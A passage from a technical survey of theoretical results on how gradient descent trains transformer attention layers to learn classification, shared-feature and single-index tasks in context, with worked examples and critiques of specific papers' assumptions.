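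The symmetry argument could help turn these results into a training theorem. With inputs uniform on the sphere, gradient descent from Q = 0 would keep Q in the form αI for these tasks too, so only the number α would change during training. A proof would still have to show that the loss has no stationary point between α = 0 and the value of α that minimizes it. For the cosine tasks, α = 0 is a stationary point because cosines are even functions, so training would have to start elsewhere.

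## What is proved for classification tasks?

A classification rule assigns every input to one of a few classes. With two classes, labelled 1 and −1, the standard example is f(x) = sign(w·x). Its boundary, where w·x = 0, is flat, but the rule is nonlinear because its output jumps there. If inputs vary continuously, the rule also has no finite Lipschitz constant, since two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close while their labels differ by 2.

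In another respect, classification is easier than predicting numbers, because the model only has to output the right sign. Suppose x is drawn from a standard Gaussian and labeled sign(x). The best linear predictor is about 0.80x. More examples don't reduce its squared error of 0.36, but its sign is correct for every x. Linear attention can therefore classify perfectly when the boundary is flat and passes through the origin.

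Most proofs about classification replace the squared error with a loss that doesn't penalise large outputs of the right sign. For a label z and an output F, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − zF), which is zero once zF reaches 1. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−zF)), and the exponential loss, exp(−zF), fall as zF grows but never reach zero. If some weights classify every training prompt correctly, gradient descent on either of these two losses makes the weights grow without bound, and only their direction can converge.

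### Linear attention and flat boundaries

In *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) draw each prompt's examples from two Gaussian classes. The class means μ_0 and μ_1 change from prompt to prompt, but both classes always have covariance Λ. A fixed sigmoid function, s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), turns the output of linear attention into a probability.

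With the value weights frozen, the logistic loss is strictly convex in Q, so gradient descent converges to the unique minimizer at a linear rate. For long training prompts, the minimizer approaches 2Λ⁻¹, and the layer outputs s((μ_1 − μ_0)·Λ⁻¹x_query). This is the true probability of the second class, and the classification rule is classical linear discriminant analysis. The layer stores Λ, which all tasks share, in its weights and gets the means from the prompt. The proof assumes that the two means are equally far from the origin in the distance that Λ defines, so that the decision boundary passes through the origin.

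*Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* (Frei and Vardi, 2024) analyses the same kind of layer with a finite number of training tasks. The two classes in each task are centred at μ and −μ. For d-dimensional inputs with identity covariance, about √d training tasks are enough for generalisation, up to logarithmic factors, if the test prompts are long and their classes are far enough apart. Each training prompt can contain a single example, but the training classes must be much farther apart than the test classes.

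The trained layer also tolerates flipped labels in test prompts. When the dimension d is high, it can reproduce the flipped labels at the prompt's own examples and still classify new queries almost optimally. When the query is one of the M examples, that example contributes about d/M to the output, which can outweigh the combined contribution of the others. No single example contributes this much when the query is new.

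### Training attention together with a feed-forward layer

Few training theorems cover a nonlinear feed-forward layer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*, prove one for softmax attention followed by a layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Their inputs have the form

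x = μ_j + cν_k,

where μ_j is one of K relevant patterns, ν_k is one of a set of irrelevant patterns, and c is a random number between −½ and ½. All the patterns are perpendicular to each other and have the same length β. A task picks two relevant patterns, labels inputs containing the first 1 and inputs containing the second −1, and gives all other inputs random labels. There are K(K − 1) such tasks.

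The guarantee makes sense only for queries that contain one of the two decisive patterns, because other queries have random labels, for which the expected hinge loss is at least 1 whatever the model outputs. On the decisive patterns, every task agrees with a linear function, since w = (μ_a − μ_b)/β² gives w·x = 1 or −1. Linear attention with suitable weights could also solve these tasks, so the theorem contributes a result about training nonlinear layers, not about learning a harder class of functions.

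Stochastic gradient descent trains the key, query and value matrices separately, along with the neurons' input weights. Only the output weights, which have equal size and random signs, stay frozen. The key and query matrices start as small multiples of the identity on the input coordinates. With β = 3 and the largest allowed starting value of 0.2, an example containing the query's relevant pattern initially gets about 1.4 times as much attention as an otherwise similar example without it. Training therefore starts with the right measure of similarity and has to strengthen it.

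The training tasks must give every relevant pattern each label equally often, or the model could partly guess a label from the query alone. A cycle of K tasks is enough: μ_1 against μ_2, μ_2 against μ_3, and so on to μ_K against μ_1. This is 1/(K − 1) of all tasks, a smaller fraction than the (K − 1)^(−1/2) that the paper gives. The following table lists the other requirements for an expected hinge loss of order ε, with K = 100, β = 3, a step size of 1, and decisive patterns making up a share α = 0.8 of the examples. The values omit constant factors.

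| Requirement | Order of growth | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | K² log K | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| Examples per training prompt | log(K)/α | 6 | 6 |
| Training steps | K √(log K) / (αβ)^(2/3) | 120 | 120 |
| Prompts per step | max(1/ε², K) log K | 460 | 46,000 |
| Prompts in total | product of the last two | 55,000 | 5.5 million |

Greater accuracy requires more prompts per step but no more steps. By contrast, in the lookup problem with squared error, the number of steps grows as the target error shrinks. This difference is possible because finite weights can bring the hinge loss to zero.

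After training, nearly all the attention goes to examples that share the query's relevant pattern. Hongkang Li's 2024 talk, *Theoretical Foundations of In-Context Learning and Chain-of-Thought*, describes a feedback effect in which attention to matching examples moves the key and query weights toward the shared pattern, which increases that attention further. The proof also relies on "lucky neurons", a constant fraction of neurons that are active at the start and remain active. These neurons learn to respond to the label part of the attention output, some to label 1 and others to label −1.

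The feed-forward layer thus reads out a label that attention has retrieved. Unlike the gated layers of Sun and colleagues, it comes after attention, so it can't supply nonlinear features for attention to use.

### Unseen patterns and pruning

Li, Wang and colleagues extend the guarantee to new relevant patterns of the form Σ_i k_i μ_i, provided that the coefficients k_i add up to at least 1. The new patterns must again be perpendicular and of length β, and the new irrelevant patterns must be combinations of the old ones. For example, (μ_1 + μ_2)/√2 qualifies because its coefficients add up to about 1.41. The coefficients of (μ_1 − μ_2)/√2 add up to 0, so the guarantee does not cover that pattern.

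The sum matters because the input part of each large neuron points along the average of the training patterns. A new pattern's effect on this part is proportional to the sum of its coefficients, so the neuron may not activate if the sum is too small. For large K, the sum of the coefficients of a random pattern of the right length is approximately standard Gaussian, so only about 16% of such patterns meet the condition that the sum be at least 1. In experiments with a three-layer GPT-2 model, the classification error was below 0.01 when the sum was at least 1 and rose when it was smaller.

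The pruning theorem concerns removing neurons after training, when a constant fraction have large weights and the rest have small ones. Removing all the small neurons leaves a loss of order ε + 1/√K, which is close to the original only when there are many patterns. Removing a fraction R of the large neurons instead causes a loss of at least order R. The loss can rise this much without any answers becoming wrong, because shrinking an output from 1 to 1 − R raises the hinge loss by R without changing the sign. In the experiments, removing large neurons did increase the classification error, but removing up to about 15% of all neurons, smallest first, did no harm.

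### Logistic regression by repeated attention

In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) use softmax attention for a different purpose than finding matching examples. Labels are y_i = sign(θ*·x_i), where θ* is a random direction for each prompt. The model outputs an estimate of θ* instead of a label for a query. Each example enters as the product z_i = y_i x_i, so θ classifies it correctly when θ·z_i is positive. The exponential loss on the prompt is

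L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i exp(−θ·z_i).

Dividing its negative gradient by the loss gives

−∇L(θ)/L(θ) = Σ_i attn_i z_i, with attn_i = exp(−θ·z_i) / Σ_j exp(−θ·z_j).

The right-hand side is exactly a softmax attention average. If the last column of the prompt holds the current estimate θ, one layer can take a step of normalised gradient descent by adding a multiple of this average to θ. For example, let z_1 = (3, 0) and z_2 = (−1, 2), and start from θ = 0. Both examples get equal weight, and a step of size 1 gives θ = (1, 1). Now θ·z_1 = 3 and θ·z_2 = 1, so the next step gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.88, with more weight on the example that the current estimate classifies by a smaller margin.

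Each repetition of the layer performs another step. The loss and its gradient both shrink as the classification improves, but dividing the gradient by the loss keeps the steps from becoming tiny. After T repetitions, the direction of θ is within order log(N)/T of the maximum-margin direction, which maximizes the smallest θ·z_i for a given length of θ. Ordinary gradient descent converges more slowly, at a rate of log log(T)/log(T).

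These are facts about suitable weights. The training theorem covers a single layer, which learns to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, θ_0 − a∇L(θ_0), from a random unit vector θ_0. The inputs are Gaussian with variance σ² in each direction, and the loss is the population squared error. Both the value matrix and the key-query matrix start at zero. By symmetry, only two numbers ever change: C_1, which scales the attention output, and C_2, which scales the matches. If N is at least of order d² and the step size at most of order 1/N, they converge at a linear rate to a point within order 1/d of

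C_1 = a exp(σ²/2), C_2 = 1.

Zhang and Cao emphasise that the layer learns normalised gradient descent from a teacher that doesn't normalise. Much of this result comes from the architecture, because in their construction any positive C_1 and C_2 give normalised gradient descent, at some step size and on inputs rescaled by C_2. Training only has to set these two numbers. In high dimensions, L(θ_0) is also close to exp(σ²/2) for most prompts, so normalised gradient descent with a fixed step size can closely match the teacher.

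The guarantee for the repeated layer allows test inputs from any log-concave distribution with mean zero and a covariance matrix of full rank. This family includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform distributions. With high probability, the distance between the estimated direction and θ* is at most of order

log(N)/(aT) + d log(ρ)/N,

where ρ is the largest of N, d, the inverse of the smallest input variance in any direction, and the inverse of the allowed failure probability. More repetitions reduce the first term, but only more examples reduce the second. For d = 20, N = 500, a = 1 and ρ = N, both terms are about 0.25 after 25 repetitions, ignoring constant factors. If the inputs have no preferred direction, a distance of 0.25 means that about 8% of new labels are wrong.

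The theorem doesn't cover training the repeated model as a whole. In experiments, Zhang and Cao trained models with 5, 10 and 20 repetitions directly on θ*. Models with more repetitions reached a lower loss, and the weights of the model with 20 repetitions had the predicted structure.

### Does softmax help with classification?

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, compare linear and softmax attention on multi-class classification. They prove that one layer of linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent for a linear classifier, and that softmax attention can carry out the kernel version described earlier. Both proofs construct suitable weights, but the evidence that training finds them is experimental.

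In the experiments, each prompt has five hidden prototypes on a sphere and 100 examples, 20 per class, with each example labelled by its nearest prototype. Trained linear attention closely matched a step of gradient descent, and trained softmax attention mostly matched the kernel version of that step. Softmax attention was more accurate, and a small case shows why. Suppose the query is at 0° on a circle, class A has examples at 0°, −45° and −90°, and class B has examples at 30°, 35° and 40°. Linear attention scores each class by summing its examples' cosines with the query, so B wins by 2.45 to 1.71, although one of A's examples coincides with the query. Softmax attention with key-query matrix 10I gives A about two-thirds of the weight.

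Dragutinović and colleagues tested the features of softmax separately to find out which mattered. A query-dependent step size with a fixed, poorly chosen kernel width helped little. A well-chosen width with a constant step size nearly matched the accuracy of full softmax attention, but had a higher loss. This is consistent with the formulas, in which, for a given width, the step size multiplies all class scores by the same positive number and so changes the model's confidence but not its choice of class.

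Two other observations would complicate a convergence proof. Some training runs produced a softmax layer that attends to the examples farthest from the query and rules out their classes. When a model with an added feed-forward layer was trained on only 16 sets of prototypes, its accuracy on new sets rose and then fell as it memorised the training sets.

For two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the best classifier has a flat boundary, so softmax offers no advantage. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, prove that a softmax head can represent this classifier exactly when prompts are infinitely long. They also prove that if the class means are not opposite each other, every point where the gradient vanishes is either a global minimum or a saddle with a downhill direction. Their global convergence theorem covers only balanced classes with opposite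 means and a special starting point. Training also uses a single fixed pair of classes, so the result does not cover learning new tasks in context. They do prove an advantage for softmax in denoising, where the model must infer which cluster a noisy point came from.

### From class labels to real-valued outputs

The three main analyses make quite different assumptions:

| | Li, Wang and colleagues | Zhang and Cao | Dragutinović and colleagues |
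|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Perpendicular patterns plus bounded noise | Gaussian in training, log-concave at test | Vectors of length 1 for softmax |
| Labels | Set by two patterns, otherwise random | Sign of a linear function, no noise | Nearest of several prototypes in experiments |
| Starting weights | Small multiples of the identity, random neurons | Zero | Small random values in experiments |
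| Proved about training | Hinge loss of order ε | Linear convergence for one layer | Nothing |

The attention mechanism of Li, Wang and colleagues would also retrieve real-valued labels, since it averages the labels that accompany the matching pattern. But their neurons only have to distinguish two labels. A real-valued version would need a proof that the neurons reproduce the retrieved number at the right scale. Under squared error, any remaining attention to wrong examples also adds to the loss, so the number of training steps would probably depend on ε. Huang and colleagues prove such a result without a feed-forward layer.

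The logistic regression proof would need a different construction to handle real-valued labels. The product y_i x_i keeps all the relevant information when labels are 1 or −1, but with real-valued labels, (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same product. The gradient of the squared error also weights each example by y_i − θ·x_i, which can be negative, whereas softmax weights are always positive. Finally, the theorem recovers only the direction of θ*, which is enough to predict the sign of a label but not its numerical value.

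The kernel construction carries over to regression almost unchanged, because the first gradient step from the zero function has the same form under squared error. In regression, the step size would affect the prediction itself, not just the model's confidence. A training guarantee would still require proving that gradient descent finds the right width and step size, and that proof is missing for classification too.

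## What is proved when all tasks share the same nonlinear features?

Many nonlinear tasks become linear once the inputs are transformed. Suppose every task has the form

f(x) = λ_1 φ_1(x) + … + λ_m φ_m(x),

where the features φ_1 to φ_m are the same in every prompt and only the coefficients λ change. Pretraining can then store the features in the weights, and the prompt only has to reveal m numbers. The gated layers of Sun and colleagues make quadratic functions learnable in this way, but their theorems do not cover gradient descent on the features. The results below do, for much more general features. They don't apply when the features depend on a direction that changes from task to task.

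### An example with three features

Let the features be 1, x and x², and let the prompt contain the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels y_−, y_0 and y_+. Three labels determine the three coefficients: the constant is y_0, the coefficient of x is (y_+ − y_−)/2, and the coefficient of x² is (y_+ + y_−)/2 − y_0. Substituting x = 2 gives the prediction

f(2) = y_− − 3y_0 + 3y_+.

For f(x) = x², the labels are 1, 0 and 1, and the prediction is 4, as it should be.

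The weights 1, −3 and 3 are the same for every quadratic function because they depend on the features and the four inputs, not on the task. If every prompt has the same inputs, a model can therefore memorise the weights without computing any features. If the inputs change from prompt to prompt, the model has to compute the features at new inputs.

A single softmax head can't produce these weights, even for fixed inputs. Its output lies between the smallest and largest labels, here 0 and 1, but the correct answer is 4. Combining several heads with positive and negative output weights removes this restriction.

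### Several softmax heads on fixed inputs

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Representations*, prove that gradient descent finds such weights for a fixed list of inputs v_1 to v_K, each of length 1. Every prompt gives labels for the same N vectors, v_1 to v_N, and the layer predicts the labels of all K. The labels are noisy:

y_k = λ·(φ(v_k) + ε_k),

where the entries of ε_k are independent Gaussians with variance τ. The features can be almost any functions of the inputs, and N can be smaller than m, in which case the labels do not determine the coefficients.

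The layer has H softmax heads. Head h has its own key-query matrix Q_h and one output weight w_{h,k} for each vector on the list. If attn_{h,i} is the attention that head h gives to example i when the query is v_k, the prediction is

ŷ_k = Σ_i y_i (Σ_h w_{h,k} attn_{h,i}).

The sum in brackets is the total weight on label y_i, which can now be negative or larger than one. Gradient descent on the population loss trains both the matrices Q_h and the output weights.

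For each query, the heads produce H attention patterns, each a list of N positive numbers. The main condition is that these patterns span all N dimensions at the start of training. Yang and colleagues show that this holds with probability 1 if there are at least N heads, the entries of every Q_h start as independent Gaussians, and the N labelled vectors all differ in some coordinate. The output weights start at zero. The coefficients in λ must be independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and the step size η_w for the output weights must be a large enough multiple of the step size for the Q_h.

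Under these conditions, the excess loss after t steps is at most

(1 − η_w ζ/(2K))^t

times its initial value. The number ζ measures how far the initial attention patterns are, for the worst query, from failing to span all N dimensions. This is a linear rate, unlike the rates for lookup on a finite list, because finite weights can reach the minimum. But the theorem gives no lower bound on ζ beyond its being positive, so it doesn't yield an explicit number of steps. If the initial Gaussians have a very small variance, all heads attend almost uniformly and ζ is close to zero.

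This result depends mainly on the spanning condition. If the attention patterns span all N dimensions, the output weights can produce any combination of labels without changing the Q_h. If the Q_h were frozen at their random starting values, the loss would be a convex quadratic in the output weights, with the same minimum. The theorem therefore does not show that the attention scores learn anything useful about the inputs.

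If the vectors on the list are linearly independent, suitable weights exist for every query with only two heads, one supplying the positive part of each combination and the other the negative part. The proof needs N heads so that gradient descent can succeed from a random start. In experiments with N = 30 labelled vectors, K = 200 and 100-dimensional inputs, the loss stopped falling far above its minimum when there were fewer than 30 heads. With 30 heads it kept falling slowly, and with 400 it diverged. A four-layer transformer did not need many heads.

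### The predictor at the end of training

The trained layer performs ridge regression on the features. It behaves as if it estimated the coefficients by minimising

Σ_i (y_i − λ·φ(v_i))² + mτ ‖λ‖²

over λ, where the sum runs over the N labelled vectors, and then used the estimate to predict the remaining labels. The second term keeps the coefficients small, which limits the effect of noise. For the labelled vectors, the layer simply returns the labels in the prompt, including their noise.

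The next table shows the result for the features 1, x and x² with labeled inputs x = −1, 0 and 1. To fit the theorem, each input would be represented by a vector of length 1. The last column uses the noiseless labels of f(x) = x², which are 1, 0 and 1.

| Query | Noise τ the layer was trained on | Weight on label at −1 | Weight on label at 0 | Weight on label at 1 | Prediction for x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
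| 0.5 | 0 | −0.13 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | −3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.66 | −1.59 | 2.40 | 3.06 |

At the query 2, weights as large as 3 would amplify the noise in the labels, so training on noisy labels makes the weights smaller. The smaller weights introduce an error on clean labels but lower the average error on noisy ones.

Yang and colleagues compare this predictor with ridge regression whose penalty is Nτ instead of mτ, which they treat as the best possible choice. They conclude that the trained layer underfits when N is smaller than m, overfits when N is larger, and does best when the two are close. This comparison is questionable because the trained layer minimises the expected squared error among all predictors that combine the labels linearly, including ridge regression with penalty Nτ. Ridge regression with that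 penalty therefore can't do better than the trained layer on average over the training tasks. Their experiment on this point measures the distance between the two predictors, not the accuracy of either.

### New coefficients, but not new inputs

The guarantee covers any new task with the same features and bounded coefficients, because the weights on the labels do not depend on λ. In experiments, when the layer was tested on coefficients with a different mean and variance, the loss was higher than on the training distribution but fell in the same way during training.

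Yang and colleagues also describe their result as generalisation to unseen examples, meaning vectors without a label in the prompt. The training loss includes the labels of all K vectors, so the layer has been trained on each of them many times. A vector outside the list has no output weight w_{h,k}, so the layer cannot make a prediction for it.

The set of labelled vectors is also fixed, so the layer only has to learn one table of N × K weights for all prompts. If a prompt instead gave labels at −1, 0 and 2 and asked for the value at 1, the correct weights would be −1/3, 1 and 1/3, and training would not have taught the layer these weights. In the main experiment, the table has 6,000 entries, and the 64 heads have 652,800 trainable parameters.

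Still, unlike the lookup proofs, the result does not require the inputs to be perpendicular or the prompt to contain a copy of the query.

### Learning the features with a network

To handle new inputs, the model needs a part that computes features. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, put a feed-forward network before a layer of linear attention. The network turns each input x into m numbers, h(x), by averaging over its neurons. A neuron with parameters (a, w) contributes aσ(w·x), where a is a vector of m numbers and σ is a smooth, bounded activation function such as the sigmoid. The attention layer then predicts

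ŷ = (1/N) Σ_i y_i h(x_i)·W h(x_query),

where W is an m × m key-query matrix. The inputs can follow any distribution with finite fourth moments. The tasks are λ·φ(x), with coefficients that are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and φ must itself be the output of some network of this form. This includes many smooth functions.

A direct analysis of gradient descent on this model would be very difficult, because the neurons and W affect each other throughout training. Kim and Suzuki simplify it with three limits:

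- Prompts are infinitely long, so the average over examples becomes an expectation and the prompt reveals the coefficients without error.
- The network has infinitely many neurons. In this mean-field limit, a probability distribution μ over neuron parameters replaces the list of neurons, and training moves this distribution. The motion is called a Wasserstein gradient flow: every neuron follows its own gradient, which depends on where all the others are.
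- The attention matrix W learns infinitely faster than the neurons. In this two-timescale limit, W is always at its best value for the current features.

The last of these limits rests on a simple fact. For fixed features, the loss is convex in W, and Kim and Suzuki prove that gradient flow on W alone converges at a linear rate if the covariance matrix of h(x) is invertible. Substituting the best W gives a loss that depends only on the neurons:

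L(μ) = ½ E‖φ(x) − C h(x)‖², with C = E[φ hᵀ] (E[h hᵀ])⁻¹.

The matrix C contains the least-squares coefficients for predicting the true features from the learned ones. The reduced loss is therefore half the squared error of that prediction, and it is zero when the learned features are an invertible linear transformation of the true ones. Attention can correct for any such transformation, so the network doesn't have to learn φ exactly.

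This formula retains very little of the in-context problem, because the limits remove the difficulty of estimating coefficients from a prompt. The difficulty of learning features remains. Kim and Suzuki point out that the same loss arises for an ordinary three-layer network trained to reproduce φ(x) directly, if its last layer also learns infinitely fast.

### Why the reduced loss has no bad local minima

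The reduced loss is not convex, but Kim and Suzuki prove that it has no local minima apart from the global ones. Their argument considers what happens when a small share s of the neurons is replaced by neurons that compute Rφ(x), where R is a matrix that stretches no vector. The features become (1 − s)h + sRφ. Let S be the covariance matrix of the remaining error φ − Ch. Because C is already the best choice, the error is uncorrelated with h, and the slope of the loss at s = 0 works out as

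−tr(R S C).

If the product SC is not zero, some choice of R makes this slope negative, so the loss can be lowered. If SC = 0, the true features split into two groups of directions, and the learned features predict one group perfectly and the other not at all.

At such a point, at least one direction of the true features is missing. That direction has variance at least r, where r is the smallest variance of the true features in any direction, so the loss is at least r/2. The only stationary points with a lower loss are the global minima.

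An example shows why these points are saddles rather than local minima, though it ignores the requirement that the features be bounded. The true features are 1, x and x² − 1, with x standard Gaussian, and the network has learned 1, x and x³ − 3x. None of the learned features is correlated with x² − 1, so the loss is 1, half the variance of x² − 1. Replacing 1% of the neurons with neurons from a correct network lowers the loss by 0.000034, and replacing 10% lowers it by 0.0041, about 120 times as much. The reduction grows roughly with the square of the fraction replaced, so the loss has zero slope in this direction but curves downward. Kim and Suzuki prove a downward curvature of at least 4L²/(mR²) at every such point, where R bounds the size of the activation function.

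This analysis allows neurons to be replaced, whereas gradient flow can only move existing ones. If no neurons are near where they would help, the loss may decrease in a direction that the flow cannot follow.

### How training gets past the saddle points

In finite dimensions, gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a saddle point like this, because the starting points that lead to it form a set of volume zero. Kim and Suzuki prove an analogous result for distributions of neurons, showing that the starting distributions that flow to a saddle lie in a countable union of lower-dimensional surfaces.

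They describe this as avoiding saddles "almost always", but acknowledge that the phrase has no exact meaning here. The space of probability distributions has no standard notion of volume, and their calculation does not address whether the flow exists and is smooth enough. The statement also gives no rate and does not rule out a flow that fails to converge.

To get rates, they modify training with a birth-death step. If the density of neurons falls below a small fraction γ of a fixed reference density anywhere, the procedure replaces a share γ of the neurons with random draws from the reference distribution. There are then always some neurons where they might be needed. Once the loss is below 0.49r, it reaches ε within a time of order

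m²/(γε).

The form of this bound follows from the slope of the loss. When the loss L is below r/2, the steepest available slope is proportional to L(r/2 − L), and the loss falls at a rate proportional to γ times the square of the slope. When L is near zero, this gives dL/dt ≈ −cγr²L² for some constant c, so the time to reach ε is of order 1/(γr²ε). Kim and Suzuki take r to be of order 1/m, which gives the factor of m² in the bound.

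They note that this rate doesn't depend on the input dimension d, but the hidden constant includes the largest ratio between the density of the true network's neurons and the reference density. If the reference distribution is uniform and the true neurons occupy half its range in each of 20 input dimensions, this ratio is at least 2²⁰, or about a million.

The bound also covers only the last part of training. With five uncorrelated features of equal variance r, the loss is 2.5r when the network has learned nothing useful, and it must fall by about 80% before the guarantee applies. Until then, training may pass close to saddle points. Kim and Suzuki bound the time needed to make progress near a saddle point, but that progress is proportional to how strongly the gradient already points in the unstable direction, which can be arbitrarily small. They conjecture that adding random perturbations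 would make the total training time polynomial.

Yamamoto, Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Hessian-guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Escaping Saddle Points*, prove a similar result for a different perturbation. Whenever the gradient becomes small, their algorithm moves all the neurons along a random vector field. It draws this field using the second derivatives of the loss, so the neurons move further in directions of strong curvature, including downward curvature. The algorithm reaches a global minimum in polynomial time if the loss is "strictly benign", meaning that every distribution of neurons has a gradient above some threshold, has a direction with enough downward curvature, or is close to a global minimum.

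Yamamoto and colleagues give the reduced loss of Kim and Suzuki as an example of a strictly benign loss, but say only that the earlier analysis "essentially" shows this. They also need the covariance matrix of the learned features to stay away from singular matrices during training, which the theory does not guarantee. The polynomial time bound therefore depends on an unproved condition, and it applies to an algorithm that nobody uses to train transformers.

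### What a finite network would still need

The guarantees above concern the limit of infinitely many neurons. Kim and Suzuki prove that a finite network stays close to the mean-field flow over any fixed period if it is wide enough. Their bound on the difference shrinks only as J^(−1/p), where J is the number of neurons and p is the number of parameters per neuron. In their experiments, m = 5 and d = 20, so p = 25, and halving the bound would take 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as many neurons. The bound also grows doubly exponentially with training time, and reaching a smaller error requires longer training.

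They say they did not try to optimise this bound, and their experiments suggest it is far too pessimistic. A network with 500 sigmoid neurons, trained with stochastic gradient descent on 10,000 prompts of 1,000 examples, converged to a global minimum. Training W together with the neurons gave a loss curve similar to that from using the best W at every step, which supports the two-timescale limit. Birth-death steps and perturbations helped considerably when the true features were linearly dependent, a case the theorems exclude.

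*Finite-Sample Approximation of Hessian-Guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Kawata, Nitanda and Suzuki, 2026) later gives better bounds for the perturbed algorithm. It tracks the difference between a finite set of neurons and the infinite limit. Downward curvature amplifies this difference and upward curvature reduces it, so instability near a saddle need not be harmful if a stable period follows. Over a fixed time, the error is about J^(−1/2) from ordinary motion and about J^(−1/4) from the random perturbations, up to arbitrarily small powers of J.

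These bounds require perturbation times chosen in advance, whereas the algorithm of Yamamoto and colleagues chooses them during training. The bounds also require the accumulated curvature along the path to satisfy a condition. Kawata and colleagues verify this condition only in a one-dimensional model with a single perturbation, not for the reduced loss of in-context learning. In the one-dimensional model, the error with J particles is about J^(−3/16) up to time J^(1/8). Ignoring constants, a million particles give an error of about 0.07 up to time 5.6.

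Besides addressing width, a full guarantee for Kim and Suzuki's model would have to let W learn at a finite speed, replace continuous time with steps of a fixed size, and allow for errors from finite prompts. It would also have to bound the time before the loss drops below r/2, without relying on the feature covariance staying invertible.

### Wide attention layers and deep transformers

Mean-field arguments can also use a distribution over attention heads. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, analyse a single layer with infinitely many softmax heads and train both the key-query and value matrices. The layer's output is an average over heads, so it is linear in their distribution, and the loss is convex in that distribution. Kim and Suzuki's model lacks this property because its features appear twice in the prediction, once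 for the examples and once for the query.

Gradient flow moves heads instead of mixing distributions, so convexity in the distribution is not enough to guarantee convergence. Petit and colleagues prove that if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. If the flow approached any other distribution, there would be a region of parameter space in which the value weights of every head keep growing. A starting distribution that covers the whole space puts some heads in this region, and their value weights would grow without limit, which contradicts convergence.

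The theorem assumes that a limit exists and gives no convergence rate. For tokens with more than one entry, it also assumes that, at every distribution that is not a minimiser, the benefit of giving a head more output weight has a non-degenerate local maximum as a function of the head's key-query matrix. This condition is hard to check for a specific set of tasks.

Petit and colleagues study next-token prediction with a fixed context length and mention in-context learning only as related work. Their theorem could in principle apply to prompts of fixed length, with f(x_query) as the target, but it would show only that the loss reaches the lowest value possible for such a layer. Showing how well that layer predicts new functions would require a separate argument.

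In *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, Liu and Herty (2026) prove a convergence rate for a single attention layer trained with random noise and weight decay. The regularised loss converges exponentially to its global minimum from any starting distribution with finite entropy and second moment. The proof uses convexity and a log-Sobolev inequality, which gives a lower bound on the speed of descent in terms of the distance from the minimum. The guaranteed rate is proportional to the noise level, so reducing the noise slows the guaranteed convergence, but it also brings the minimum closer to that of the original loss.

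This theorem is even further from in-context learning. It fixes a single distribution of input tokens and compares the average output token with a target. The model therefore makes the same prediction whatever the target is, whereas in-context learning requires predictions that change with the prompt. The convexity argument would still work with many prompts, because each prediction would be a constant plus a linear function of the distribution of heads. But Liu and Herty do not prove convergence for that case.

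For deep transformers, Liu and Herty prove only local convergence. Because each layer's output is the next layer's input, the prediction is no longer linear in the distribution of heads, and the loss is no longer convex. Their theorem instead assumes that small changes in the weights can move the output in every direction at the start of training. This condition continues to hold if the weights stay close to their initial values, and keeping them close requires a small initial loss.

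The initial loss may need to be very close to the minimum. For example, if the sensitivity of the output to the weights, as measured by the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, lies between 0.1 and 1 at the start and changes at a rate of at most 1 as the weights move, the initial loss must be within about 0.000003 of the minimum. Liu and Herty leave open whether deep transformers have bad local minima or whether a global guarantee is possible. Kim and Suzuki's model shows that a non-convex loss need not have bad local minima, but their argument uses an explicit formula for the best attention weights, which is not available for a stack of softmax layers.

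## How much training does a transformer need to learn single-index functions in context?

A single-index function depends on its input only through one direction, f(x) = g(b·x), where b is a unit vector. When b changes from prompt to prompt, so do the useful features, and a fixed list that works for every prompt can be very long. For g(z) = z³ − 3z and directions anywhere in 100 dimensions, the list needs 171,700 features. If every b lies in the same five-dimensional subspace, 35 features are enough, but the transformer has to learn that subspace during training.

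Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) proved in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* that gradient-based training can teach a transformer to learn single-index functions in context, and they worked out how many tasks and examples this takes. In their result and most later ones, the amount of pretraining needed grows with the full input dimension d, while the length of the test prompt depends only on the dimension r of the subspace.

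### Hermite polynomials and the two exponents

These proofs take the entries of x to be independent standard Gaussians, so z = b·x is a standard Gaussian too. The natural building blocks for g are then the Hermite polynomials. The first three are

He_1(z) = z, He_2(z) = z² − 1, He_3(z) = z³ − 3z.

For a standard Gaussian z, any two different Hermite polynomials He_j(z) and He_k(z) are uncorrelated, and the mean square of He_k(z) is k!. Every function g with a finite mean square is a constant plus a weighted sum of these polynomials, where the coefficient of He_k is E[g(z) He_k(z)]/k!. The information exponent of g is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which this coefficient is not zero.

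The function g(z) = z³ − 3z has information exponent 3, so b can't be estimated by the simplest method, which is to average y_i x_i over the examples. That average approaches E[g(z)z] b, and E[g(z)z] = E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0, so a longer prompt doesn't help.

Linear attention on the raw inputs has the same limitation. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, show that it uses only the He_1 part of g and treats the rest as label noise. When g has no He_1 part, longer prompts and more varied tasks make no difference. By their formula, fitting the layer by unregularised least squares on 20,000 training prompts, with 100-dimensional inputs and noiseless labels, gives twice the error of always answering zero.

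Transforming the labels first can reveal the direction. The table shows the effect of squaring or cubing the labels of g(z) = z³ − 3z.

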